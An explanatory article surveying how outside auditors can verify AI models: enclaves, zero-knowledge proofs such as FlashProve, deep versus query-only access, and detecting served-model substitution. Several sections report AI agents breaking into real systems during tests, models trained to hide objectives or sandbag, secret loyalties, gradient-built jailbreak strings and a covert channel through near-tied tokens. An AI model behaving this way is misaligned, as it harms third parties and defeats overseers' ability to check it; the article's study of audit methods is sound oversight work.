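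The prototype ran Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, though the design also allows secret questions. Amazon's enclaves had no GPU, so the model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. The cost of 100,000 tokens was about 48 times higher, at $5.80 instead of $0.12. The paper's figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. To fit the model into memory, the researchers had to compress it and shorten the text it could handle. It then scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full version. A company could exploit such differences by having an auditor test one version and selling another.

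*Attestable Audits* predicts that GPU enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times, and measurements on Nvidia's chips have since found a far smaller one. It also suggests running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves. This would make the score harder to forge but the weights and questions easier to steal, because an attacker would need to break only one of the enclaves to get them.

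Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a chip maker. On their own, they keep the developer's model secret but not the auditor's questions, because the developer has to know the questions to run the model on them and prove the result. An auditor could deal with this by revealing the questions only after the developer has committed to its weights, and never using them again.

The proofs for a single test of a medium-sized model no longer take an unreasonable amount of time. Suppose a test has 12,000 question-and-answer pairs averaging 300 tokens each, or 3.6 million tokens in total. One chip would need about 18 days at 15 minutes per 2,048 tokens, the rate given earlier for a 13-billion-parameter model. It would need about 19 hours at the 53 tokens a second that the vendor Attestable reports for a 31-billion-parameter model. The auditor would still have to write 12,000 new questions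 for the next test.

### Which audits fit in an enclave

A fixed set of questions is the easiest case, because the two sides can approve the code once and reuse it with new questions. Medical testing works the same way. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that evaluates medical AI models on patient records inside enclaves, so that neither the hospital nor the model's owner has to expose its data.

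An auditor should also be able to read each answer before choosing the next question, if both sides approve a program that only passes prompts to the model and returns its answers. The auditor would then need new approval only to run new code. At the 2024 trial's pace of about 27 minutes of human work per experiment, 20 small experiments would take about nine hours. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay double-blind tests more than computing does. They hope to make checking an enclave as simple as looking for the padlock icon in a web browser.

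Experiments on the model's internal activity are harder to run in an enclave, because the results can reveal the weights. Tests in which AI agents need internet access are also harder. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that the institute gave agents internet access during cybersecurity tests to match the tools a real attacker would have. Some of the agents used it to act against real systems, and the institute has since tightened its controls. An open connection could also let the auditor's questions leak out of the enclave, so the auditor would have to build a simulated internet inside it.

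Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make such tests safer. They suggest that if a model altered its weights or the test software, the hash would no longer match the attestation and the machine would stop. This would require continuous checking, but enclaves typically measure their software only once, at startup.

Much of a full audit can't happen in an enclave. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's security practices, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, which means reading records and interviewing staff.

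Model size is the other constraint. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte, which is more than the combined memory of 12 H100s. An eight-GPU Blackwell machine, with about 1.4 terabytes of GPU memory, could hold it in a single enclave, but larger models need several machines, each of which has to pass attestation and encrypt its traffic with the others. Trask and colleagues name this multi-machine setup as their next milestone, along with a way to run an evaluator's code without revealing the model's architecture. The hardware may arrive soon. Google Cloud's *What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in October* advertises confidential computing alongside its new machines based on Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

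Even with encryption, whoever runs the cloud can see when the machines exchange data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that these timings could reveal proprietary details of a model spread over many GPUs. A developer may therefore hesitate to put its largest model in a rival's cloud, although an independent cloud would protect the auditor better than the developer's own.

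## What can auditors find with deeper access than queries?

Suppose a model writes sound computer code but inserts a security flaw whenever a request mentions a particular ministry. An auditor can ask it 12,000 secret questions inside an enclave, and the model will still pass if none of them mentions the ministry. To find the flaw, the auditor must either mention the ministry by chance or have more than query access to the model.

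*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by how much access the developer gives. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, code, records and staff.

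### Inside the model

Queries can prove that a failure exists, since one transcript of the model explaining how to make a nerve agent is enough. They can't prove that the model will always refuse, even after a thousand refusals, because the next prompt might work.

If the auditor can also see output probabilities, it can measure failures that are too rare to observe. A model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Suppose a forbidden answer begins with three tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 1%, 2% and 0.5%. The chance of getting all three is

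0.01 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.000001

or one in a million. An auditor who sees only finished answers would need about a million tries to see this beginning once. With the probabilities, a single calculation is enough.

Fine-tuning shows whether a dangerous ability is gone or only hidden. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid that training. An auditor who can only ask questions can't easily tell whether a model lacks information about nerve agents or has it and refuses to share it, but a little fine-tuning makes the difference clear. The difference matters if someone steals the weights or the developer lets customers fine-tune the model.

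Internal activity means the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model works. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to users' politics. Queries can only produce examples of answers that do or don't look like pandering. With access to the internal numbers, the auditor can train a small classifier, called a probe, to guess whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the probe does no better than chance, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics and so can't be adjusting its answers to them. That is better evidence than examples of answers, though a more sophisticated probe might succeed where a simple one fails.

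Someone with the full weights can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. Attackers use gradients to build strings of apparent gibberish that make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Nobody would guess such a string, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens, but gradients indicate which substitutions are worth trying. Auditors who can only query a model can sometimes reuse strings built against open models, which have also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. But this only finds weaknesses that the audited model shares with the open one.

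An auditor doesn't necessarily need its own copy of the weights to do any of this. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, a sufficiently flexible remote interface allows every white-box technique and prevents only copying the model. The other advantage of having a copy is that the developer can't watch what the auditor does with it.

### Around the model

Auditors who can inspect the training data can find problems that querying the model might miss. Casper and colleagues mention two investigations of widely used training datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material others had overlooked. A model trained on such material might never reproduce it, however many queries auditors ran.

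Logs record what models did even when nobody was testing for that behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic noticed the gap in August because it was assembling transcripts to show to METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases of similar severity.

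Logs can also show why a model did something. METR investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. What the agents wrote at the time was better evidence of their motive than the same model's answers to later questions would have been.

Internal documents let auditors check a developer's arithmetic. In May 2026 METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff about how they used the models. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which mattered because the sample was small. METR also objected to the framing of the survey's questions, and said that on the report's evidence alone it would probably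 have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Staff are useful mainly because they can tell an auditor things nobody wrote down, such as why the company dropped a safety measure, which experiments it abandoned, or where to find logs that the official search missed. But they may be wrong or loyal to their employer, so an auditor would want to check what they say against the records.

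### The case against query-only audits

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need this deeper access whenever the stakes call for a high level of scrutiny. Their argument has six premises:

1. A model has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Guessing is an unreliable way to find backdoors and other failures that ordinary tests miss.
2. Queries reach the whole product at once. If a harmful request fails, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer.
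3. The results depend on the auditor's choice of questions. A developer who knows the questions can correct those answers and leave the underlying flaw alone.
4. Queries show what a model decided but are a poor guide to why. When language models explain their own decisions, the explanation often differs from the reasoning that produced the answer.
5. A bad answer doesn't tell the developer how to repair the model. Training on the bad examples may leave the cause in place.
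6. Methods that use the weights, the internal activity or the developer's records do better on each of these points.

Some of the premises are easier to work around than others. A developer can switch off the filters for an auditor without revealing any weights, and Anthropic says this is standard in cybersecurity tests. Running secret questions in an enclave largely deals with the third premise. The fifth premise is more of a problem for the developer than for someone who only wants to check a claim.

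The first premise is much harder to dispute, because no finite set of questions can rule out a bad answer to some other question. But it shows only that queries are limited. The sixth premise is needed to show that deeper access would help, and whether it holds depends on how well the deeper methods work. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for reading a model's internal activity are imperfect, and that nobody has worked out how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

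### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access and should have to justify anything further. Their main reason is that black-box access lets auditors test the actual system. A skewed dataset is a reason to suspect that a model discriminates, but the developer may have corrected for the skew in training. If the model rejects a job applicant and accepts an otherwise identical one of another race, that is direct evidence about the model's own behaviour.

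They also have practical reasons. The auditor doesn't need to see trade secrets or personal data. The same test works on models built in different ways and still works after the developer changes its training methods. It is cheap enough to repeat often, and the auditor can run it before release, on situations that haven't happened yet.

To decide how much more access an audit needs, Cen and Alur treat the audit as a statistical test. The test's starting assumption serves as a legal presumption, and whoever disputes it bears the burden of proof. Suppose a company claims that its model gives harmful answers to at most 1% of one class of requests, and the auditor sends 500 of them. If the law presumes that the company is right, and the auditor may wrongly accuse an honest company no more than 5% of the time, the auditor needs at least ten harmful answers to reject the claim. If the law presumes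 that the model is unsafe, the company has to prove that the rate is below 1%. With the same 5% limit on wrongly passing an unsafe model, it can do so only if the auditor finds at most one harmful answer. A company whose model gives two to nine harmful answers therefore passes only if the law presumes that its claim is right.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box audits can't reveal what the developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and may not produce the evidence that a lawsuit needs. Casper and colleagues don't suggest giving up queries. The papers differ in the kind of claim each has in mind. Queries are well suited to checking how often a hiring tool treats applicants unfairly, because the auditor can draw a representative sample of applications. A representative sample of requests is nearly useless for examining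 the model that is biased against one ministry.

### A planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), an experiment led by Anthropic, Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret aim and asked teams of auditors to find it.

The aim was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, even where users would prefer something else. The researchers first made up 52 quirks, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and trained the model on invented documents that said reward models had them. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the quirks. It also began to exploit the other five, which it had only read about. This suggested that it had learned the general aim and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to admit any of this when asked.

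Four teams looked for the model's aim. The three that had the weights and the training data all found it, using a mixture of training-data searches, awkward prompts and tools for reading internal activity. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the aim.

This result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was always going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The data may have been unusually helpful, because the researchers planted the aim through documents about reward models, which any team with the data could find by searching for them. An aim that arose by accident might not leave such obvious evidence.

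The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, whereas a real auditor doesn't know this and may report a problem in a model that has none. Still, the experiment established that skilled people with deep access can sometimes find an aim that a model has learned to conceal, which nobody had previously shown in a blind test of this kind.

Later, when they already knew the answer, the researchers tried more techniques, including having the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model had been trained to keep its quirks secret in its usual role as an assistant, but it could reveal information about them when writing as the user. This technique doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it does require more control over the conversation's format than an ordinary chat window gives.

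### Larger tests and less tidy results

*AuditBench*, published by Sheshadri and colleagues in 2026, used 56 models instead of one, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An AI agent did the auditing, so the researchers could repeat the audit with different tools. The agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used other models to generate varied prompts. Tools for reading internal activity sometimes helped, but several that had worked well when tested alone didn't make the agent more successful.

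This counts against the sixth premise, at least for now. Access to the weights helps only to the extent that the auditor can use them, and today's agents seem better at asking questions than at interpreting internal numbers. The planting method also mattered. Models trained on documents describing their behaviour were much easier to catch than models trained on examples of it, so the 2025 experiment probably used a model that was easier to catch.

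The UK's AI Security Institute studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would look harmless if it failed the relevant test on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Queries failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated weaker models. Examining the models' internal activity looked more promising, but was also inconclusive.

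Fine-tuning worked best at recovering the hidden ability. Training on a single correct demonstration was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This may not matter much for a safety test, because a regulator who wants to know what the model can do at its best finds out either way and can investigate deceit later. However, the method requires permission to fine-tune the model, which few outside evaluators have.

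One of the behaviours in *AuditBench* was loyalty to a particular country. A model with a secret loyalty tends to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state while appearing to serve whoever is using it. The model that sabotages one ministry's code could have such a loyalty. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that a few people could use such models to seize power, because the models might be working inside an army or a government long before anyone noticed their loyalty.

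A secret loyalty may be the hardest target for an audit, because whoever planted it wants it to stay hidden. It can stay inactive until a rare event that the auditor has no reason to simulate. If the culprit works for the developer, they may also have removed the training data that would reveal it before the auditor arrives. The auditor would then have to look for signs of the removal, by comparing the data with a commitment made before training or by interviewing colleagues who noticed something odd. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. A secret loyalty would be one form of such misalignment, and queries alone could do little to confirm that a model has none.

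### Deep access without a copy

Developers can reduce the risk of leaking secrets, the usual objection to deeper access, by letting auditors work on a model remotely through an interface while the weights stay on the developers' servers. Casper and colleagues describe a version of this interface that uses mock models, much as OpenMined's PySyft does.

But the results can give away the weights even if the interface never releases them. In simplified form, one layer of a model multiplies a list of input numbers x by a table of weights W to get an output:

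y = Wx

If x contains 10,000 numbers, an auditor who sees x and y for 10,000 suitably different inputs can solve the equations and recover the whole table. The interface therefore has to limit how much internal activity it returns, for example by sending only a probe's result. Casper and colleagues expect disputes over which requests are safe, and suggest a process for settling them. They regard building an interface that is at once flexible, thorough and secure as an unsolved research problem.

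Alternatively, auditors can examine the model in a secure room at the developer's offices. This gives them more freedom than an interface, and removing a large model's weights unnoticed would be difficult. It also requires more staff. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors for nuclear sites. They add that auditors can sign the same confidentiality agreements as employees, and that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. That seems right for know-how, which employees take with them to new jobs, but it is less reassuring if an auditor works for several competing developers in turn.

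Some documents are too sensitive even for that, or too numerous to read. An AI tool could read them inside the company and answer the auditor's questions, so that only a summary leaves the company. But the tool may leave things out. In Anthropic's first search for break-ins, an AI agent searched in good faith and still missed a whole set of transcripts. To partly reduce this risk, the company could let the auditor read a small random sample of the originals, as a verifier does with a training log.

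An audit's reliability also depends on whose tools the auditor uses. In Anthropic's August 2026 report, Claude reviews the company's misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but a model that was hiding misalignment would be an unreliable reviewer of its own assessment. An outside auditor would do better to use a different company's model, or at least to write the instructions for the review and watch it run.

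### What METR saw at Anthropic

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models that they used internally. They also showed it the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and shared some unpublished information.

Other engagements were narrower. In June 2026 METR tested Claude Mythos 5 mainly through an ordinary programming interface. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities because too few of the tasks were hard enough. METR had more evidence when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic gave it ten working days of access with visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. Most of this evidence came from Anthropic, which could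 also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

The review of 20 October examined a broader claim, made in Anthropic's August risk report, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Anthropic had rated it "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They could check whether the argument was coherent, but they had no transcripts or experiments to check its facts against. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, METR made small changes to the wording, clarified some points and improved some of its methodology, but kept its conclusions.

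Even this limited access let the reviewers see examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers' best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also argued that its models were unlikely to be severely misaligned and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if they were, but the reviewers were much less convinced by those claims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

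The conclusion understandably rested on capabilities, because a model that can't do something usually fails when it tries, whereas a model with bad intentions may behave well until it matters. METR's reviews of earlier models had a similar basis. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on the models' limited abilities, and in its March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR was partly reassured by weeks of public use without a major incident. But such evidence stops being reassuring as models improve, and the June test suggests that outsiders may struggle to tell when it has, at least if they can only query the model.

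By November, Anthropic had given METR much deeper access, sharing a private version of its report and a large amount of other unpublished data so that METR could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again concluded that the catastrophic risk had been low, but that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

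The public can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say that this had happened and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. It also said that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. That makes its absence more serious, because another expert might have read it differently.

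Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September against relying on this sort of verdict. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks that developers' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then draw their own conclusions and judge the investigators' work, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra accepts that some trade secrets will have to stay unpublished. In the November assessment, though, those secrets included most of the best evidence, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement where they might otherwise have relied on Anthropic's.

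## Is the model being served the one that was tested?

An auditor's findings apply to the model the auditor tested, but the company can start serving something else the next day. It may train the model further, and even a little fine-tuning can undo most of a model's training to refuse harmful requests. It may quantize the model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs faster on fewer chips. It may also route some requests to a different model.

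Quantization can be hard to notice. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in its usual 16-bit format with an 8-bit version. The two scored 83.2% and 83.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but their most probable next tokens differed at 4.5% of positions in a collection of Wikipedia text. The findings of an audit based on average scores would probably still hold for the 8-bit version, but those of an audit that looked for rare failures might not.

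*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls it model substitution when a provider secretly uses a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. The provider may be the developer or a reseller that the developer doesn't control. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways a provider can save money, such as skipping some of the model's layers, dropping the early part of a long conversation, cutting the model's hidden reasoning short, or returning a stored answer to a similar question.

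A published hash of the weights identifies one particular file, but nothing in an answer shows which file produced it. A company could publish the hash of its large model and answer every request with a small one. To rule this out, an outsider needs evidence that ties a particular answer to the hashed weights.

### Comparing answers

The least demanding method requires only permission to send queries. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as two-sample testing, a standard problem in statistics. Its public dataset has a million answers from five models, including quantized and watermarked versions.

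Suppose the original model answers a certain question with "Queens" 60% of the time, and the quantized version does so 50% of the time. If the auditor accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest provider, it needs about 385 answers from each source for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the provider sends only a tenth of its requests to the quantized version, the service answers "Queens" 59% of the time, and the auditor needs about 38,000 answers from each source. Real tests need fewer answers to each prompt because they pool many prompts and compare whole answers, but sending a tenth as many requests to the quantized version still multiplies the number of answers needed by about a hundred.

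Relays are services that pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. A relay may send only some requests to the wrong model, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) treats this partial substitution as a separate problem. Its method estimates the share of requests that go to the wrong model. The main benchmark covers 16 models from 10 families, so it includes swaps between closely related models as well as more obvious ones.

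*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. One service's answers, sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, were statistically different from the official models' answers on both competition mathematics and hard science questions. A separate fingerprinting method also pointed to a mismatch. But a difference doesn't identify the cause, which could be other settings or hidden instructions rather than a different model. A service that passes the test could still be dishonest, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor sampled.

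A provider that expects a test can also prepare for it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers providers that substitute models at random, recognise benchmark questions and treat them differently, or limit the information they return. An auditor can disguise its questions as ordinary traffic, but it still has to guess which requests the provider will treat honestly.

Another difficulty is getting a trusted copy of the model to compare with the one being served. Anyone can run a model whose weights are public. For a closed model, the auditor can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service, but if the developer is suspected of switching models, there may be no independent copy. The auditor could instead save a large set of answers during the audit and repeat the prompts later. This might reveal a change, as long as the developer can't recognise the prompts.

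### Rerunning a request with a margin for noise

A verifier that has the weights can check an answer by rerunning the request with the same random seed. If the provider used those weights, the rerun should choose almost all the same tokens. Rounding noise should change a choice only when two tokens were nearly tied, whereas a substitute model will often choose a different token even when there was no near-tie. *DiFR*, the 2025 method by Karvonen and colleagues that Amodo is using in its pilot, allows for noise in this way.

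*TOPLOC* compares the model's internal numbers instead of its words. Rounding noise would completely change an ordinary hash, so TOPLOC uses a locality-sensitive hash, which changes little when the numbers change little. The provider sends this hash with its answer, and the verifier compares it with one from its own rerun. In tests on several types of GPU, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms.

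The margin for noise still leaves a dishonest provider some freedom. If two tokens are nearly tied, either one will pass, so the choice between them can carry one bit of a secret message. If that happens once in every 50 tokens, a 1,000-token answer can carry 20 bits. Cankaya cites a 2025 paper by Rinberg and colleagues on this kind of hidden communication, and notes that statistical checks can limit it but can't eliminate it. This matters little to a customer who just wants the right model, but much more if someone could use the answers to smuggle weights out of a data centre.

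### Matching every bit

Exact re-execution removes that margin, but it requires the provider to disclose its setup and batch sizes. The rounding errors then become useful evidence because they depend on the whole setup. In Cankaya's experiments, the number format affected them most, followed by the software for the model's attention layers and then the type of chip. Batch size was among the smaller influences. A provider that secretly switched to a lower precision would therefore produce a large mismatch.

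The verifier also doesn't need to see other customers' messages, because in the experiments the contents of the other requests in a batch never changed the result.

An exact match is stronger evidence about which model produced the answer than about whether the chips were doing other work, because different batch sizes sometimes gave exactly the same numbers. This occasionally happened with neighbouring sizes, such as four and five, while the model was generating text. When the model was processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size made no difference. In such cases, a provider could add an unreported request to the batch without changing the answer the verifier checks.

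Song objects that all these reruns require the weights, the full prompt and the seed, which customers of a closed model never have. An auditor in a secure room might have them, but everyone else would have to trust that auditor.

### FlashProve

A zero-knowledge proof lets the customer check an answer without any of these secrets. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from the universities EPFL and MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Because Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, so the prover does far less arithmetic than if the model used all its parameters.

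The process has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights. Preparing it takes about 39 minutes, and each customer downloads 6.5 megabytes.
2. The provider answers requests and keeps a record of them.
3. Later, the prover processes the recorded requests in batches. It streams the weights through the GPU a few layers at a time and proves that the committed model produces the recorded output.
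4. The customer checks the proof on an ordinary processor.

An auditor can ask for proofs while testing the model. If customers later receive proofs that match the same commitment, they know their answers came from the weights the auditor tested.

A random sample of the model's calculations would probably miss a single false number, so the prover first spreads any error across a longer list of numbers. In simplified form, it treats the original numbers as points on a curve, extends the curve to more points, for example twice as many, and commits to all of them with a Merkle tree. Two different curves of this kind can meet at only a limited number of points, so one false number changes at least half of the extended list. Forty random checks would then miss the error only about once in a trillion times. A hash of the commitment determines which points the prover must reveal, so the prover can't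 choose convenient ones and nobody has to send it a challenge.

On one H100 and 24 processor cores, FlashProve handles 111 tokens a second for batches of 24 requests but only 17 for a single request, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. Even the slower speed is a big advance on the only earlier proof for this model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve would need about a minute for a single request of that length, or an average of nine seconds per request in a full batch.

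The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, thousands of times larger than the text. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one. That wait is acceptable for an auditor, but a chatbot user is unlikely to tolerate it for every message.

A mistake in the verifier could make it accept false proofs, so the team wrote a fast verifier in C++ and a slower one in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and that the Lean verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. Anthropic's AI model Claude helped build the system. Constantin reports that the team wanted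 machine-checked guarantees partly because Claude's choices can be hard to audit.

Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code. No part of the prover is formally verified. A bug in it shouldn't make a correct verifier accept a false proof, but it could expose information about the weights.

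### What a proof covers

FlashProve can handle only 1,024 tokens of context per request, too few for a long document or most work by AI agents. By default, according to Solberg, each proof checks only one output token. The proof shows that this token was the model's most probable continuation of the text before it. The speed of 110 tokens a second therefore counts all the text the prover processes. A batch of 24 proofs takes about 221 seconds, so one GPU confirms only one output token roughly every nine seconds.

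FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply, but its rule is looser than requiring each token to be the most probable one. It also doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use. If a provider cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes as valid.

A deeper problem is that FlashProve's proofs cover a version of Maverick that computes with whole numbers, based on a 4-bit release of the weights, while providers normally serve models with floating-point numbers. In two sets of text, the integer version's most probable token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If the differences were independent and occurred at the lower rate, the two versions would agree throughout a 100-token reply less than 0.1% of the time. An honest provider that served the 16-bit model would therefore often be unable to prove its answers with FlashProve.

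The provider could serve the integer version instead, so that customers get exactly the model its proofs cover. Otherwise the verifier has to tolerate some differences between the served model and the proven one, which may let a compressed model pass. In Solberg's own tests, on a different model and proof system, an 8-bit version agreed with the 16-bit original at 95.5% of positions, but the provable integer version agreed with it at only 86.3%. A tolerance wide enough to pass a provider that honestly serves the 16-bit model would probably also pass one that serves the 8-bit version. The verifier might still catch a much smaller model.

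Song also objects that proving a different version can leak information about the model's hidden calculations. If the provider can't produce a proof for some answers, each failure reveals a little, because it depends on those calculations. Someone who sent enough requests could exploit these failures even if the successful proofs revealed nothing.

Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". That is fair, because FlashProve has shown that a proof can cover a very large model on one GPU, but not that it can cover an ordinary chatbot conversation.

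### Proving one request in 1,000

Proving a request took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model with ordinary serving software, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Song describes the comparison as one with the time needed to read a prompt, so the ratio for a service that writes long replies could be different. At these costs, few providers would prove every answer. But if a provider proves one request in 1,000, the extra computing is only

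72 ÷ 1,000 = 7.2%

or 9.4% at the higher ratio.

Suppose a service answers a million requests a day and proves 1,000 of them. If it uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests, and every proof of a substituted answer fails, the chance of catching it in one day is

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

This estimate is too optimistic if each proof checks a single token, because the cheaper model will often choose the same one. If checks expose only a tenth of the substituted answers they examine, the chance of detecting the substitution within a day is lower, at 63%, but within a week it is still 99.9%.

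Sampling is less likely to catch a provider that cheats only one customer. If one in 1,000 requests is sampled and that customer sends 1,000 requests, there is a 37% chance that none of them is in the sample. A regulator worried that a model treats one ministry differently would need to sample that ministry's requests at a higher rate, without telling the provider which ones.

For sampling to deter substitution, the provider must make several commitments before anyone chooses the sample:

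- It commits to the weights, the number format and the program that runs them, and the auditor confirms that it tested the model under that commitment.
- It commits to every request and reply, along with the seed, the settings and any hidden instructions, which can change how an unchanged model behaves. Customers should be able to check that the log contains their own conversations.
- It agrees to a method for choosing the sample that it can't predict or influence, such as a random number from the verifier after the log closes.
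- It agrees on what happens if it fails to produce a proof. Otherwise it could blame every failure on a malfunction.

If the provider didn't commit to its replies, it could run the real model after the selection and prove the new reply instead of the one the customer received.

FlashProve's commitment also supports only a limited number of proofs, because each proof uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests in batches of 24. A service that proved all of its million daily requests would need a new commitment after about 16 days, whereas a service that proved 1,000 a day could keep the same commitment for decades. The service would need to provide evidence that each new commitment contains the same weights as the old one, or the link to the audit would be lost.

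### Other proof systems

Solberg's system, Sable, covers more of each reply. It proves every generated token, the stopping rule and, when the model chooses tokens at random, the use of an agreed seed. It can handle texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Proving 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took 92.5 seconds and would cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model.

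However, Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. The proofs could still be useful for checking whether a reseller is serving an open model, since its weights are already public. Each proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes. The integer model scores 81.8% on MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original.

The startup Attestable is developing proofs as a commercial product. It announced $20 million in seed funding in August 2026, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. Its system can handle at most 16,000 tokens and requires integer arithmetic for the model's matrix multiplications. The company describes both limitations as temporary and labels its benchmarks on a single H100 as alpha results.

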